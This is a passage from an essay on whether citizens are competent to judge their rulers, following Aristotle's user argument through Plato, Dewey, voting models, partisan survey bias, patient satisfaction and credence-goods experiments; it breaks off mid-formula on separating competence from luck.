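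Plato might reply that ordinary citizens aren't users but onlookers, like people who admire a painted flute. Moss points to a passage in the *Republic* where Socrates compares a democratic city to a cloak embroidered in many colours. He says many people would probably judge it the most beautiful constitution, as women and children do when they see colourful things. But citizens also wear the cloak, and they know whether it keeps them warm, whatever they think of its colours. Plato's charge is more apt for a citizen who admires a general's speeches than for one who has spent the winter short of bread.

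Plato can also accept that government is for the benefit of the governed without letting them judge it. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates argues against Thrasymachus, who holds that rulers rule for their own advantage. As Harte sets out the argument, each skill benefits whatever is in its care, so medicine benefits sick bodies and shepherding aims at what is best for the sheep. But sheep can't assess a shepherd, so benefiting from a skill isn't enough to make someone a competent judge of it.

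Aristotle agrees that rule over free people is for their good, so he too needs a reason to think they can tell whether they are getting it. Chapter 6 of Book III suggests one. A helmsman looks after the crew but, unlike a shepherd with his sheep, also belongs to the group he looks after. Aristotle says that citizens who are equals expect to take turns in office, each looking after the others' interests while in power. When rulers and ruled are the same kind of people and change places, the ruled can understand what the ruler is trying to do for them.

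But in chapter 4 of the same book (1277b), Aristotle makes the ruler the user. He is asking whether a good man and a good citizen have the same virtues. He says a man learns to rule free people by obeying, as he learns to command cavalry by serving under a cavalry commander, and a good citizen should be able both to rule and to obey. But practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, is a virtue that belongs only to the ruler, and the subject's virtue is only true opinion. Aristotle compares the subject to a flute-maker and the ruler to the flute-player who uses the flute.

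These roles and states of mind are the same as in Book X of the *Republic*, and the reverse of those in the user argument. If the ruled are flute-makers, they should take orders from their magistrates rather than audit them, and nobody is left to judge the ruler. The problem is worse if Aristotle also accepts Plato's view that the flute-maker has correct beliefs about flutes because he listens to the flute-player. Jurors would then take their opinion of a magistrate from the magistrate himself, and would be unlikely to convict him.

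The two comparisons may concern different products. In chapter 4, the product is presumably the work that the ruled do under orders, such as a cavalryman's riding, which the commander uses. In the user argument, the product is what the magistrate achieves. A cavalryman would then be a maker during the campaign and a user afterwards, when he and his neighbours live with the result. This reading lets Aristotle keep both comparisons, but it limits what the cavalryman can judge. He knows that the city lost the battle, but he may not know whether a wiser commander would have won it.

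Aristotle's definition of a citizen suggests another solution. Early in Book III, he says that jurors and members of the assembly hold a kind of office with no fixed term, and that it would be ridiculous to deny that people with so much power govern. On this definition, the citizens at an audit are themselves ruling. They are like the flute-player, and the magistrate is like the flute-maker who carries out the player's orders. This fits Demosthenes' view that an ambassador should answer for whether he followed his instructions.

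It also suggests where the citizens might get the practical wisdom that chapter 4 reserves for rulers. In the collective argument, each of the many has a share of good sense, and the Greek word is *phronesis*, which Jowett translates as "practical wisdom" in chapter 4. A court might therefore have enough of it even if no single juror does. Aristotle doesn't connect the two chapters this way, and if he did, his case would rest mainly on the collective argument. The people would be a single user with one verdict, and they could give a magistrate orders in advance as well as judge him afterwards.

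The householder and the guest, however, are individuals, which suggests that the user in the user argument is each person who lives with the results. Unlike the flute-player, this user may know that something is wrong without being able to tell the maker how to fix it.

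## Agreement on what results are for

Aristotle's householder, pilot and guest already know what the things they judge are for. A house is for living in and a rudder is for steering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains his view with the example of a knife, which nobody can properly describe without mentioning that it cuts. When the purpose is settled, the user only has to judge how well the thing serves it. But citizens judging a year's government often disagree about what it should have achieved, so they may reach opposite verdicts on the same results.

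Plato thought that disagreements of this kind were the hardest to settle. In his *Euthyphro* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), Socrates says that people can settle a dispute about numbers by arithmetic, one about size by measuring, and one about weight by weighing. They become enemies, he says, when they disagree about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad. An Athenian who suspected a baker of selling light loaves could weigh one, but he had no similar way to settle whether the corn commissioners should have kept bread cheap at the farmers' expense.

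### What citizens disagree about

Two chapters before the user argument, Aristotle describes a dispute of this kind. Oligarchs think the rich deserve more power because of their wealth, while democrats think all citizens deserve equal power because they are equally free. He says each side mistakes part of justice for the whole.

Aristotle thinks both sides overlook what a city is for. If people had formed it to make money, the oligarchs would be right, since someone who put one mina (a sum of silver) into a fund of a hundred shouldn't draw as much as the person who put in the other ninety-nine. But he denies that cities exist for profit. Nor do they exist only for trade or mutual protection, he argues, because the Etruscans and Carthaginians had treaties covering both and were still not fellow citizens. He thinks a city exists for a good life, so those who govern well have to care whether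 its citizens are virtuous.

Each answer implies a different test for a magistrate. Investors would ask about their returns, and allies would ask whether anyone had robbed or invaded them. Aristotle would also ask whether the citizens had become better people.

Aristotle doesn't think most people share his view of happiness. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness, but that people disagree about what happiness is. Most people take it to be something obvious, such as pleasure, wealth or honour, while the wise give a different account. The people who audit magistrates under Solon's arrangement are therefore likely to judge them by ends that Aristotle considers mistaken.

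Aristotle also says, in the chapter on oligarchs and democrats, that most people are "bad judges in their own case". He is talking about people assessing their own claims to power, but a citizen at an audit may also be asking whether he received his due. Similarly, a guest who thinks he deserved the best cut of meat may call a good feast a bad one.

A city can avoid some of this dispute by giving each official a narrow task. Aristotle says that the end of medicine is health and the end of strategy is victory, so citizens can judge a general by whether he wins without first agreeing on what makes life good. But someone has to decide how much to spend on the army and how much on grain. Aristotle gives that decision to politics, which he calls the master art because its end includes the ends of all the others. When citizens judge the government as a whole, they can again disagree about what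 makes life good.

In political science, *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) draws a similar distinction between "valence issues", on which nearly everyone wants the same result, and "position issues", on which people want different ones. Honest government is a valence issue, and whether to ban alcohol is a position issue. The user argument works more easily for valence issues, because voters only have to judge who achieved the result.

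But few records consist only of valence issues. *Party strategies*, a later overview by Magyar, Wagner and Zur, treats competition over competence and competition over policy as complementary, since parties engage in both. Even goals that everyone shares can conflict when money is short, and then people have to decide which matters more.

### One record, three verdicts

Suppose a merchant, a border farmer and a labourer are judging the same ruler. All three want the city to be rich, safe and fairly equal. They agree that it scores 9 out of 10 for wealth, 5 for equality and, because raiders burned farms along the border, 2 for safety. They differ only in how much weight they give each goal.

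| Citizen | Weight on wealth | Weight on safety | Weight on equality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Farmer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Labourer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

Each citizen multiplies each of the three results by the weight he gives it, then adds the products to get an overall score. The merchant's score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5. The ruler passes by two votes to one if the pass mark is 5, but fails by the same margin if it is 6.

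The three don't disagree about trade or defence, and none of them has the facts wrong, so an expert who knew far more about both subjects couldn't correct them. Disagreement about ends therefore weakens both the expert's and the citizen's claim to judge, unless there are also experts on ends, as Plato believed.

Aristotle might object to the arithmetic. In III.12, where he discusses claims to office, he considers whether being very tall could outweigh being slightly more virtuous. If it could, some amount of height would equal some amount of virtue, and every good could be compared with every other, which he thinks is impossible. If wealth and safety can't be compared either, the citizens can't work out even their own scores, and their dispute is harder to settle than it appears from the table.

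### Playing voters off against each other

A ruler can also exploit his judges' disagreements. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) shows how in one part of its mathematical model of re-election. The ruler produces benefits, in an amount that depends on his effort and on luck, and divides them among the voters. Each voter cares only about his own share and announces in advance the smallest share that will win his vote. The ruler needs only a majority, so he gives the voters who asked for the least exactly what they asked for, until he has a majority, and gives everyone else nothing.

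Suppose three voters ask for 10, 8 and 6 sacks of grain. The ruler gives the two who asked for less their 8 and 6 sacks. The first voter gets nothing, and would have done better to ask for 7. But if he asks for 7, the voter who asked for 8 gets nothing and has a reason to ask for less. This undercutting stops only when everyone asks for nothing, and the ruler then stays in office without doing any work. A challenger can't help the voters by promising them more, because once in office he would have the same reasons to break his promise.

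The voters regain control if they all judge the ruler by the same overall measure, which in the model is the total he produces. He can then no longer win by favouring some of them, so they have as much power over him as a single voter would. Ferejohn admits that voters would disagree about which measure to use, and that politicians would tempt groups to abandon it for their own advantage.

The result is extreme because the model assumes that rulers can divide everything they produce and that voters care only about themselves. Real rulers can't divide everything, since a city wall also protects the people who voted against it, and real voters don't care only about themselves. Ferejohn cites evidence that many voters judge governments by the national economy, and suggests that his model may help explain why. But he also expects similar trouble whenever voters' preferences are so diverse that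 no policy can hold a majority against every alternative.

The user argument fits governments less well than houses. A householder is a good judge of his house because he lives in it, and he has no reason to consider anyone else's. If every citizen judges the government the same way, by how it treats him, a ruler can satisfy just over half of them and neglect the rest. Citizens need to judge how the government treats everyone, though each has experienced only how it treats him.

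Agreeing on one measure also has drawbacks. Total output doesn't depend on who receives it, so the labourer would have to give up his concern for equality to agree to it. A single measure can also gradually stop serving the purpose it was meant to serve.

### Different views of the same economy

People who agree on a measure may still disagree about how it has changed. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, studied a survey of Americans from 1988, at the end of the Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency. Interviewers asked whether inflation and unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Inflation had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent, and unemployment from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. Yet more than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse, and fewer than 8 per cent said it had got much better. Among strong Republicans, 13 per cent said it had got worse and 47 per cent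 said it had got much better.

Hardly anyone wants higher inflation, which makes it a valence issue. Of the ten changes in conditions and policy that Bartels examined for 1988, seven showed strong partisan differences. The exceptions were the budget deficit, defence spending and efforts against racial discrimination, which he says were the only three on which people substantially disagreed about the right policy. This may be because saying inflation rose clearly criticises the president, while saying defence spending rose could be criticism or praise. If so, agreement on goals may give partisans more reason to misreport results.

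The facts still had some influence. In 2000, after eight years under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, most strong Republicans accepted that the economy had improved, though they rated the improvement lower than strong Democrats did. Most strong Democrats thought the country's moral climate had declined.

It is also unclear how far people believe their partisan answers. In two experiments, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people small sums for correct answers and for admitting they didn't know, which sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Many respondents had apparently been cheering for their side. An earlier version of the paper's conclusion, quoted by Nieman Lab (2013), warned researchers not to take partisan survey answers at face value. This is reassuring about what citizens know, but less so about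 how they vote, because voters aren't paid for accuracy and can also vote to cheer for their side.

Partisans can also accept a figure without changing their verdict. Parker (2013) gives the example of a one per cent rise in unemployment, which Republicans might call large and Democrats small. The Conversation's *A tale of two GDPs* describes survey analyses in which people became less likely to say that the stock market mattered when it conflicted with their story about the economy. In the earlier example, the farmer would be doing the same if he supported the ruler and decided after the raids that safety wasn't so important. Someone who decides how much each kind of result matters only after seeing the results can excuse any of them, whereas citizens who decided beforehand can still be disappointed, even if they disagree with each other about what matters.

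The effect of results on approval also depends on whom people already support. Lebo and Cassino (2007), in *The Aggregated Consequences of Motivated Reasoning*, found that under presidents of both parties, inflation and unemployment barely changed the president's ratings from members of his own party but did change his ratings from other partisans. Economic results therefore affect a ruler's approval mainly through people outside the ruler's party.

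Better-informed judges may not be fairer either. The American Prospect's *Partisan self-deception* reports a study by Christopher Achen and Bartels of what voters believed about the falling budget deficit under Clinton. Partisans who knew more about politics deceived themselves more, while the answers of the least informed followed neither the facts nor their party. This somewhat supports Aristotle against the critic who would leave audits to the knowledgeable. But the evidence comes from American party politics, and Athens had no organised parties of that kind.

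### Getting used to bad results

Citizens may also approve of a ruler because they have learned to expect little. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compares this to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A preference is "adaptive" if someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, without choosing to. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people living in lasting poverty, and to women in societies that give them few opportunities. Someone who has gone without enough food or schooling all her life may say she is content because she has never been able to expect anything else.

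If they are right, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a ruler is good. A man who grew up in a cold house may not think to complain about the cold. A government that has been bad for thirty years might even get a better verdict than one that has been bad for one year, because its citizens have had longer to get used to it.

Aristotle's observation that people value most what they lack seems to point the other way. He says that the same man often identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Both observations could be true if people feel a recent loss keenly but grow used to a permanent one. Either way, the standard for judging results changes, and a ruler who ends an epidemic may find that his citizens, now healthy, judge him on their incomes.

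Sen and Nussbaum propose looking at what people are able to do and be, such as live a long life or get an education, and not only at how satisfied they feel. This corrects for low expectations, but it gives power to whoever decides which abilities to look at. Aristotle's critic would want that person to be an expert.

Comparison is another remedy, and it leaves the judgement with the user. A guest who has eaten other cooks' food is less likely to enjoy a bad dinner. Aristotle had his students collect information on the governments of 158 cities, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but most citizens had long experience of only one government.

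### Agreement about evils

One reply is that citizens don't need to agree on what is good if they agree on what is terrible. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund lists six "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He wanted a standard that people with very different values could accept for judging whether democracy makes better decisions than chance. Citizens could use the same list to judge a ruler.

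Aristotle himself relies on this kind of agreement when he calls plunder by the rich or the poor unjust before settling who should rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people in modern Western societies disagree about the best end for a human life and mostly ask their governments to keep them safe while they pursue their own. Athenian auditors likewise looked for theft and bribery, which an official could deny but hardly defend.

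But agreeing that something is evil doesn't settle who is guilty of it. Later in the *Euthyphro*, Socrates points out that nobody in court argues that a wrongdoer should go unpunished. People argue about who did wrong, what he did and when. In Euthyphro's own case, his father tied up a servant who had killed a man, and the servant died before the father heard from religious advisers what to do with him. People who agree that murder is wrong can still disagree about whether this was murder. Similarly, some citizens may blame a general for starting a war while others think he prevented a worse one.

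Citizens also have to weigh evils against each other. Closing a harbour may slow an epidemic but cause hunger, and citizens who fear both may disagree about whether the ruler was right to close it. Bartels also found that partisans disagreed about whether inflation and unemployment had risen, even though nearly everyone dislikes both.

The list is most useful for judging rulers who cause disasters. Most years have no famine or collapse, and citizens then can't use the list to choose between two tolerable rulers. Aristotle would add that a city whose citizens ask only for protection from harm is no more than an alliance.

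### Voting without agreement

The other reply is that a vote can combine different standards. Athenian jurors didn't have to agree on their reasons, because each dropped a ballot for or against the official. The merchant, the farmer and the labourer could do the same, each weighing the results in his own way.

This always produces a verdict if they are judging one ruler, but the verdict may not say much about how well he governed. Suppose that the three citizens also judge two other rulers. Ruler A is the one from the earlier example, with 9 for wealth, 2 for safety and 5 for equality. Ruler B's results are 5, 9 and 2, and ruler C's are 2, 5 and 9. With the same weights as before, the overall scores are:

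| Citizen | Ruler A | Ruler B | Ruler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Farmer | 4.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Labourer | 5.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

If the citizens vote on two rulers at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Voting on each ruler separately avoids the cycle but doesn't help much, because all three rulers pass by two votes to one if the pass mark is 5, and all three fail if it is 6. Ruler A keeps his post at the lower mark while the farms burn, because the merchant and the labourer are satisfied. If the higher mark is used, a successor who responds to the farmer's complaint by making the border safe, but reduces wealth and equality to do it, could end up with B's record and fail as well.

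A ruler who scored 7 for wealth, safety and equality would get 7 from all three citizens, whatever their weights, and would pass at either mark. Citizens who disagree about ends can therefore still recognise a ruler who is better in every respect, but they may not be able to tell from their votes which ruler to prefer when each is better in some respects and worse in others.

Athens made the jurors' task easier by having them vote on particular charges. The accuser wrote the offence on a tablet, so the jury could decide whether the official had committed it without agreeing on what counted as a good year in office.

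## What people can tell from using something

Citizens who agree on what a ruler should achieve must still be able to tell whether he achieved it. Aristotle's diner can judge a meal because he tastes it. Plato had used cookery to make the opposite point. In the *Gorgias* (1925 translation), a dialogue about rhetoric, people enjoy a cook's food without knowing whether it is good for them.

### The doctor before a jury of children

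Socrates argues in the dialogue that some arts look after the body and the soul, while other practices imitate these arts and only give pleasure. Medicine is a genuine art, and cookery is its imitation. The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body, but he aims at pleasure and can't explain the nature of what he offers. Socrates thinks a doctor would starve to death if he had to compete with a cook over who understood healthy food, and the judges were children or men with no more sense than children. He says that rhetoric imitates justice in the same way, so orators correspond to the cook and Athenian jurors to the children.

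Later Socrates predicts that if anyone ever prosecutes him, he will be like a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children. The cook tells them that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter medicine, while the cook has always given them plenty of nice things to eat. Most of this is true, and the doctor could truthfully answer that he did it all for their health, but Plato has Socrates expect only an uproar from such a jury.

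Storey's *Mere Appearances* explains why Plato thought this mistake was so common. People without knowledge have to judge by how things appear, and bodily pleasures such as food appear good even when they are harmful. Storey compares this to an optical illusion, such as a straight stick that looks bent in water. The sweets seem good to the children and the medicine seems bad, and swallowing them doesn't correct that impression.

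Aristotle could reply that the children are good judges of taste and go wrong only when they treat taste as evidence about health. His diner avoids that mistake because he is judging a feast rather than a diet. This defends the diner, but it leaves open whether citizens should judge a ruler by what they experience under him.

He could also object to the timing of the trial. The children judge the doctor while he is still treating them, whereas the user argument concerns a finished product. A month later, a child whose fever has gone might feel differently about the bitter medicine, and a man whose broken leg has mended knows that he can walk. So patients can judge some of what doctors produce once the treatment is over. But Socrates also says that many people seem to be in good condition when only a doctor or a trainer would notice that they aren't. These people can't tell from how they feel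 that something is wrong until the illness gets worse.

### Wine and car repairs

Economists make a similar distinction between dinners and medicine. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a classification that began with Phillip Nelson in 1970. Some goods, like petrol, are so familiar that buyers know what they are getting. Buyers can judge "search goods", like clothes, by inspecting them before paying, but can judge "experience goods", like wine, only by consuming them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added "credence goods", such as car repairs and medical treatment, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards.

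Economists use the last term in two ways. Sometimes they mean that the buyer can tell how well off he is but not whether he got what he needed. For example, a driver knows his car is running again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. At other times they mean that the buyer knows what he wants but can't tell whether he got it. For example, someone who wants tuna caught without harming dolphins can't tell from the taste whether he got it.

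A mechanic can cheat a driver by doing more work than the car needs, doing too little, or charging for work he never did. A magistrate could cheat a city in the same ways, by building a wall it doesn't need, building one that won't stand, or charging it for stone that nobody laid. Of these, users have a good chance of noticing only the badly built wall, and they may not notice it until an enemy attacks.

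Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study that suggests how much this ignorance can harm patients. The average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier than other people, or more afraid of surgery, so this doesn't prove that surgeons exploited other patients. But we would expect this difference if surgeons found it harder to sell unnecessary operations to people who could judge whether they needed them.

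The same service can belong to more than one of these classes. A patient can look at the ward before he agrees to stay, and during his stay he learns whether the nurses come when he calls, but he may never learn whether he needed the operation. It is therefore more useful to ask which qualities of a service its users can judge than whether they can judge the service as a whole.

### Where the shoe pinches

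The American philosopher John Dewey gave the user a more limited role than Aristotle did. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

Dewey was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought that responsible administrators understood public affairs better than the confused ordinary citizen. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, reads Dewey as replying that rule by experts defeats itself. On this reading, experts who become a separate class that nobody else can contradict lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, and so stop being wise. Even a skilled shoemaker will go on making shoes that pinch if he never hears from his customers.

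Aristotle's critic could accept most of this and still have a panel of experts hear citizens' complaints and decide whether the magistrate was at fault. Dewey's comparison shows that experts need information from users, but not that users should have the final say. One further argument for giving users the final say is that experts may ignore complaints from people who have no power over them.

Dewey's comparison distinguishes detecting a fault, diagnosing its cause and prescribing a cure, all of which can be called "judging". The wearer detects a fault when he feels the shoe pinch. The cause may be a narrow shoe or a bunion, and the cure may be stretching the leather or seeing a surgeon. The wearer is best placed to detect the fault, but he has no special advantage in diagnosing it and may be very bad at prescribing a cure.

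A citizen only has to notice a problem to start an audit. If he reports that the price of bread has doubled, the court has something to investigate. To choose the next magistrate well, he also needs to know what caused the problem. A man who knows only that his shoe pinches can't tell whether changing shoemakers would help, because the cause may be a bunion.

Users also make mistakes in detecting faults. A person whose feet have nerve damage from diabetes may not feel that a shoe is injuring him. Someone else may return a good pair of boots because they hurt before he has worn them in. Plato's children raise a similar false alarm when they complain about the doctor, while the driver who happily pays for an unnecessary gearbox misses a real fault. Asking users to complain more readily would reduce missed faults but increase false alarms.

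Using something can also teach people what they want. According to Rydenfelt, in *Pragmatism, social inquiry and the method of democracy*, Dewey thought of a public policy as an experiment whose consequences test both whether the policy achieved its aim and whether the aim was worth having. For example, a man might order elegant shoes, get exactly what he ordered, and discover after a week that he would rather have had comfortable ones. Citizens who start with different aims may therefore come closer to agreement after living with a policy, though this is not guaranteed. Dewey admitted that the consequences of a policy are harder to isolate than the results of a physical experiment.

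### Satisfied patients

In medicine, researchers can check users' verdicts by comparing what patients think of their doctors with what later happens to those patients.

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, did this with a national survey of American adults. Patients said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed them respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one score and divided the patients into four groups, from least to most satisfied. They compared the groups' hospital admissions and spending in the following year (51,946 people) and their deaths up to the end of 2006 (36,428 people, followed for an average of 3.9 years).

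The most satisfied patients had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied, spent 8.8 per cent more on health care and had a 26 per cent higher risk of dying. These comparisons adjust for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, how healthy the patients said they were and how much care they had already used.

One possible explanation is that some doctors please patients by giving them unnecessary care, much as the cook in Plato's *Gorgias* pleases people without regard for their health. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that patients often ask for tests and treatments of little or no benefit, that doctors often agree, and that patients are more satisfied when their doctors agree. Other research found that doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced scans for acute back pain. Unnecessary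 care can do harm, through side effects for example, so a doctor who provides it to please patients might be both popular and dangerous.

Another explanation is that very sick people depend on their doctors, are grateful to them, and die sooner anyway. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out patients who rated their own health as poor and had at least three chronic diseases. The difference in the risk of death grew to 44 per cent. The most satisfied patients were also healthier on average than the least satisfied at the start of the study. These findings make the explanation less likely, but the researchers could still have missed illnesses that the survey didn't measure well.

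The result is also statistically fragile. Only 1,396 people died, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 26 per cent figure runs from 5 to 53. The risk was clearly higher only in the most satisfied group, while the two middle groups had about the same risk as the least satisfied. If doctors put patients in more danger the more they pleased them, one would expect the risk to rise from group to group. Some of the same researchers reopened the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), where they acknowledged that the first study had included few deaths and that critics thought it might not have adjusted enough for illness.

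Other findings support the patients' judgement. *Health Investment Management and Healthcare Quality in the Public System* reports that studies have generally linked higher satisfaction with lower mortality, although some found that patients at high risk of death were more satisfied. According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of the research, patients who were more satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study of major surgery in which hospitals with higher patient ratings cost Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, an average of $2,698 less per patient. Much of the saving came from care after the operation and fewer readmissions.

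These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what the patients were rating. A patient about to go home knows whether anyone has explained which pills to take and when to call for help. If nobody has, he is more likely to return to hospital, so his complaint is a good warning. He knows much less about whether his doctor prescribed the right drug. Fenton and colleagues cite a study of frail older people in which satisfaction had no association with the technical quality of their care. This finding is more useful for assessing the user argument than the one about deaths, because it directly compares patients' opinions with the part of their care that they can't easily judge.

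Ratings can also reflect things that a doctor didn't cause. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used the same national survey for 2010 and 2011, found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied with their care. Good care may have made them healthier, but healthy people may also be easier to please. In that case, a doctor with healthier patients will get better ratings without giving better care.

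Four of the five questions that Fenton and colleagues used were about communication. No one can judge better than the patient whether he understood an explanation, but it would be a mistake to use his answer to measure everything else the doctor did.

### Buying repairs that nobody can inspect

Dulleck and colleagues set up a laboratory market for credence goods to find out what protects people who can't judge what they buy. They recruited 936 students, who traded by computer for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers.

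In each round, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big. The buyer didn't know which, but the seller found out once the buyer agreed to trade. A big repair solved either problem, while a small repair solved only a small one. A repair that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer. A small repair cost the seller 2 points and a big one cost 6. Each seller set a price for each kind of repair. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Afterwards, the buyer learned whether the repair had worked and what he had paid.

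The buyer could therefore detect a failure, but not always cheating. If his problem needed only a small repair, the repairer could make it and charge for a big one. The result would work, and the buyer would have no way of knowing he had been overcharged.

Economic theory predicts that this market will collapse if everyone is rational and selfish. A seller will always do the small repair and charge for the big one. The buyer then has a one in two chance of getting a repair that works, so buying is worth 5 points to him on average before he pays. He gets 1.6 points if he doesn't buy, and prices are whole numbers, so he will pay at most 3. At that price the seller makes 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 1.6 he would get by not trading, so no price suits both of them.

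The experimenters then tried two rules. Under "liability", the seller had to do a repair that worked, though he could still overcharge for it. Under "verifiability", he could do either repair but had to charge the price of the one he did. In theory, either rule alone should be enough. In other versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or choose among sellers by price.

| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Big problems that got a small repair | Share of possible gains achieved |
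|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Repair must work | 82% | ruled out | 84% |
| Price must match the repair | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Both rules | 82% | ruled out | 81% |
| No rules, buyers recognise sellers | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| No rules, buyers choose among sellers | 73% | 73% | 13% |

The market didn't collapse without rules, partly because some people are honest. About a quarter of the sellers did the right repair in every round. But buyers earned only 1 point a round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out.

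Requiring the repair to work made a large difference, but requiring honest bills made almost none because of the prices sellers chose. They most often charged 6 points for a small repair and 8 for a big one. At those prices a seller made 4 points on a small repair and only 2 on a big one, so he still had a reason to do too little even if he billed honestly. The two prices needed to differ by 4, as the costs did, to remove that temptation, and sellers hardly ever set them that way. Two of the researchers had earlier suggested that mechanics could prove they had replaced parts by leaving the old ones in the customer's boot. After the experiment, they concluded that this wouldn't solve the problem.

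Buyers learned from experience. After a repair that worked, they traded in 57 per cent of the following rounds, compared with 32 per cent after one that failed. Buyers were more willing to trade when they could recognise sellers, but sellers did not do the right repair more often. The researchers suggest that giving sellers a chance to build a reputation may even have made buyers too trusting.

Reputation worked much better in similar experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues treat as a special case of their own. The buyer in those experiments always needed high quality, so he always found out when a seller had cheated him, which made the good an experience good, like a dinner. In the repair market, a cheat whose customers happened to have small problems looked exactly like an honest seller. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this as one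 reason reputation had a weaker effect there. Another reason they suggest is that their buyers knew only their own history with a seller, not other buyers' experiences. A public record of complaints, like the tablets that Athenians handed to the examiners, might have helped.

At first sight, the experiment supports judging by results. A rule that the repair had to work helped buyers far more than a rule that the bill had to match the work, even though the buyers knew nothing about repairs. This suggests that Athens's auditors, who spent much of their effort on accounts, might have done better to look more at results.

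But the computer enforced the rule by preventing sellers from doing too little. A real court would have to establish that the repair had failed, and Dulleck and colleagues point out that this can be hard even when the customer is sure, since a patient can't prove that he is in pain. The outcome may also depend on what the customer did himself. Buyers also paid more on average when sellers had to do repairs that worked. Sellers still overcharged in 75 per cent of the cases where they had the chance, so someone has to inspect the accounts even when the results are good.

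The students in the experiment also rarely did unnecessary repairs, but unnecessary treatment seems to be a major problem in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues suggest the difference arises because insurers pay the bills, sellers don't set the prices, and doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis have reason to do too much if patients can sue them for doing too little. Punishing visible failures can therefore encourage unnecessary work that goes unnoticed.

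### Public services that resemble a dinner

Government services differ in how much their users can tell, and most of them have a side that users can't see.

| Service | What the user can tell | What stays hidden from him |
|---|---|---|
| Street cleaning | Whether his street is clean | Whether the contractor overcharged |
| Buses | Whether they arrive and how crowded they are | Whether the operator maintains the brakes |
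| Schools | Whether lessons are clear and teachers are kind | Whether pupils could have learned more |
| Courts | How long his case took and whether he got a hearing | Whether the judge got the law right |
| Food inspection | Very little | Whether inspectors prevented an illness |

Street cleaning is the closest example to Aristotle's dinner. The resident sees the result every day, knows what a clean street looks like, and doesn't have to work out what would have happened otherwise. An expert could tell him how to clean the street more cheaply but could hardly correct him about whether it was clean. Bus passengers are in nearly the same position as long as they are judging punctuality.

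People who use a court can give good evidence about some parts of its work and poor evidence about others. Someone who has lost his case can reliably report that the judge interrupted him, but his belief that the judge misread the law is much weaker evidence, especially since he would probably believe it even if the judge was right. An appeal court of lawyers can check the law, and it makes sense to ask litigants about delays.

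Food inspection is a credence good, meaning that people can't readily judge its quality even after using it. When it works, they don't see the illnesses it prevented. A city that dismissed its inspectors would save money, and for a while the food would taste the same. Citizens judging by results might approve of the cut, and because some harms take years to appear, the mistake could last a long time.

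Aristotle's diner also depends on inspectors. He is the best judge of whether the fish is tender and well seasoned, but he can't taste every kind of contamination. If he falls ill the next day, he may suspect the cook, but something he ate at another meal could have caused the illness.

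## Tracing a result back to the ruler

A diner who dislikes his soup knows who cooked it, but a citizen whose wages have fallen often can't tell whether the government caused the fall, made it worse or kept it from being larger. This is a problem of attribution, or working out how much of a result was due to the ruler and how much to luck or other people. Athenians who paid too much for bread likewise couldn't tell from the price whether to blame the corn commissioners or the harvest.

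### Competence and luck

We can set out the problem by treating the result of each term in office as a sum:

result = competence + luck

Citizens see only the total of the ruler's competence and luck. Competence is what the ruler's own ability adds, and in this simple version it stays the same from term to term. Luck is everything else, such as harvests, foreign wars and the world economy, and it changes each term.

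How much they can learn from the total depends on how much rulers differ in competence and how much luck varies. Statisticians measure both with the variance, which is larger the more widely a quantity spreads around its average. Over several terms good and bad luck partly cancel out, so if a judge averages a ruler's results over n terms, the variance due to luck falls to one nth of what it was. The variance due to competence stays the same. The weight that a rational judge puts on the record is the share of the remaining variance that comes from competence:

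weight = (n × variance of competence) ÷ (n × variance of competence + variance of luck)

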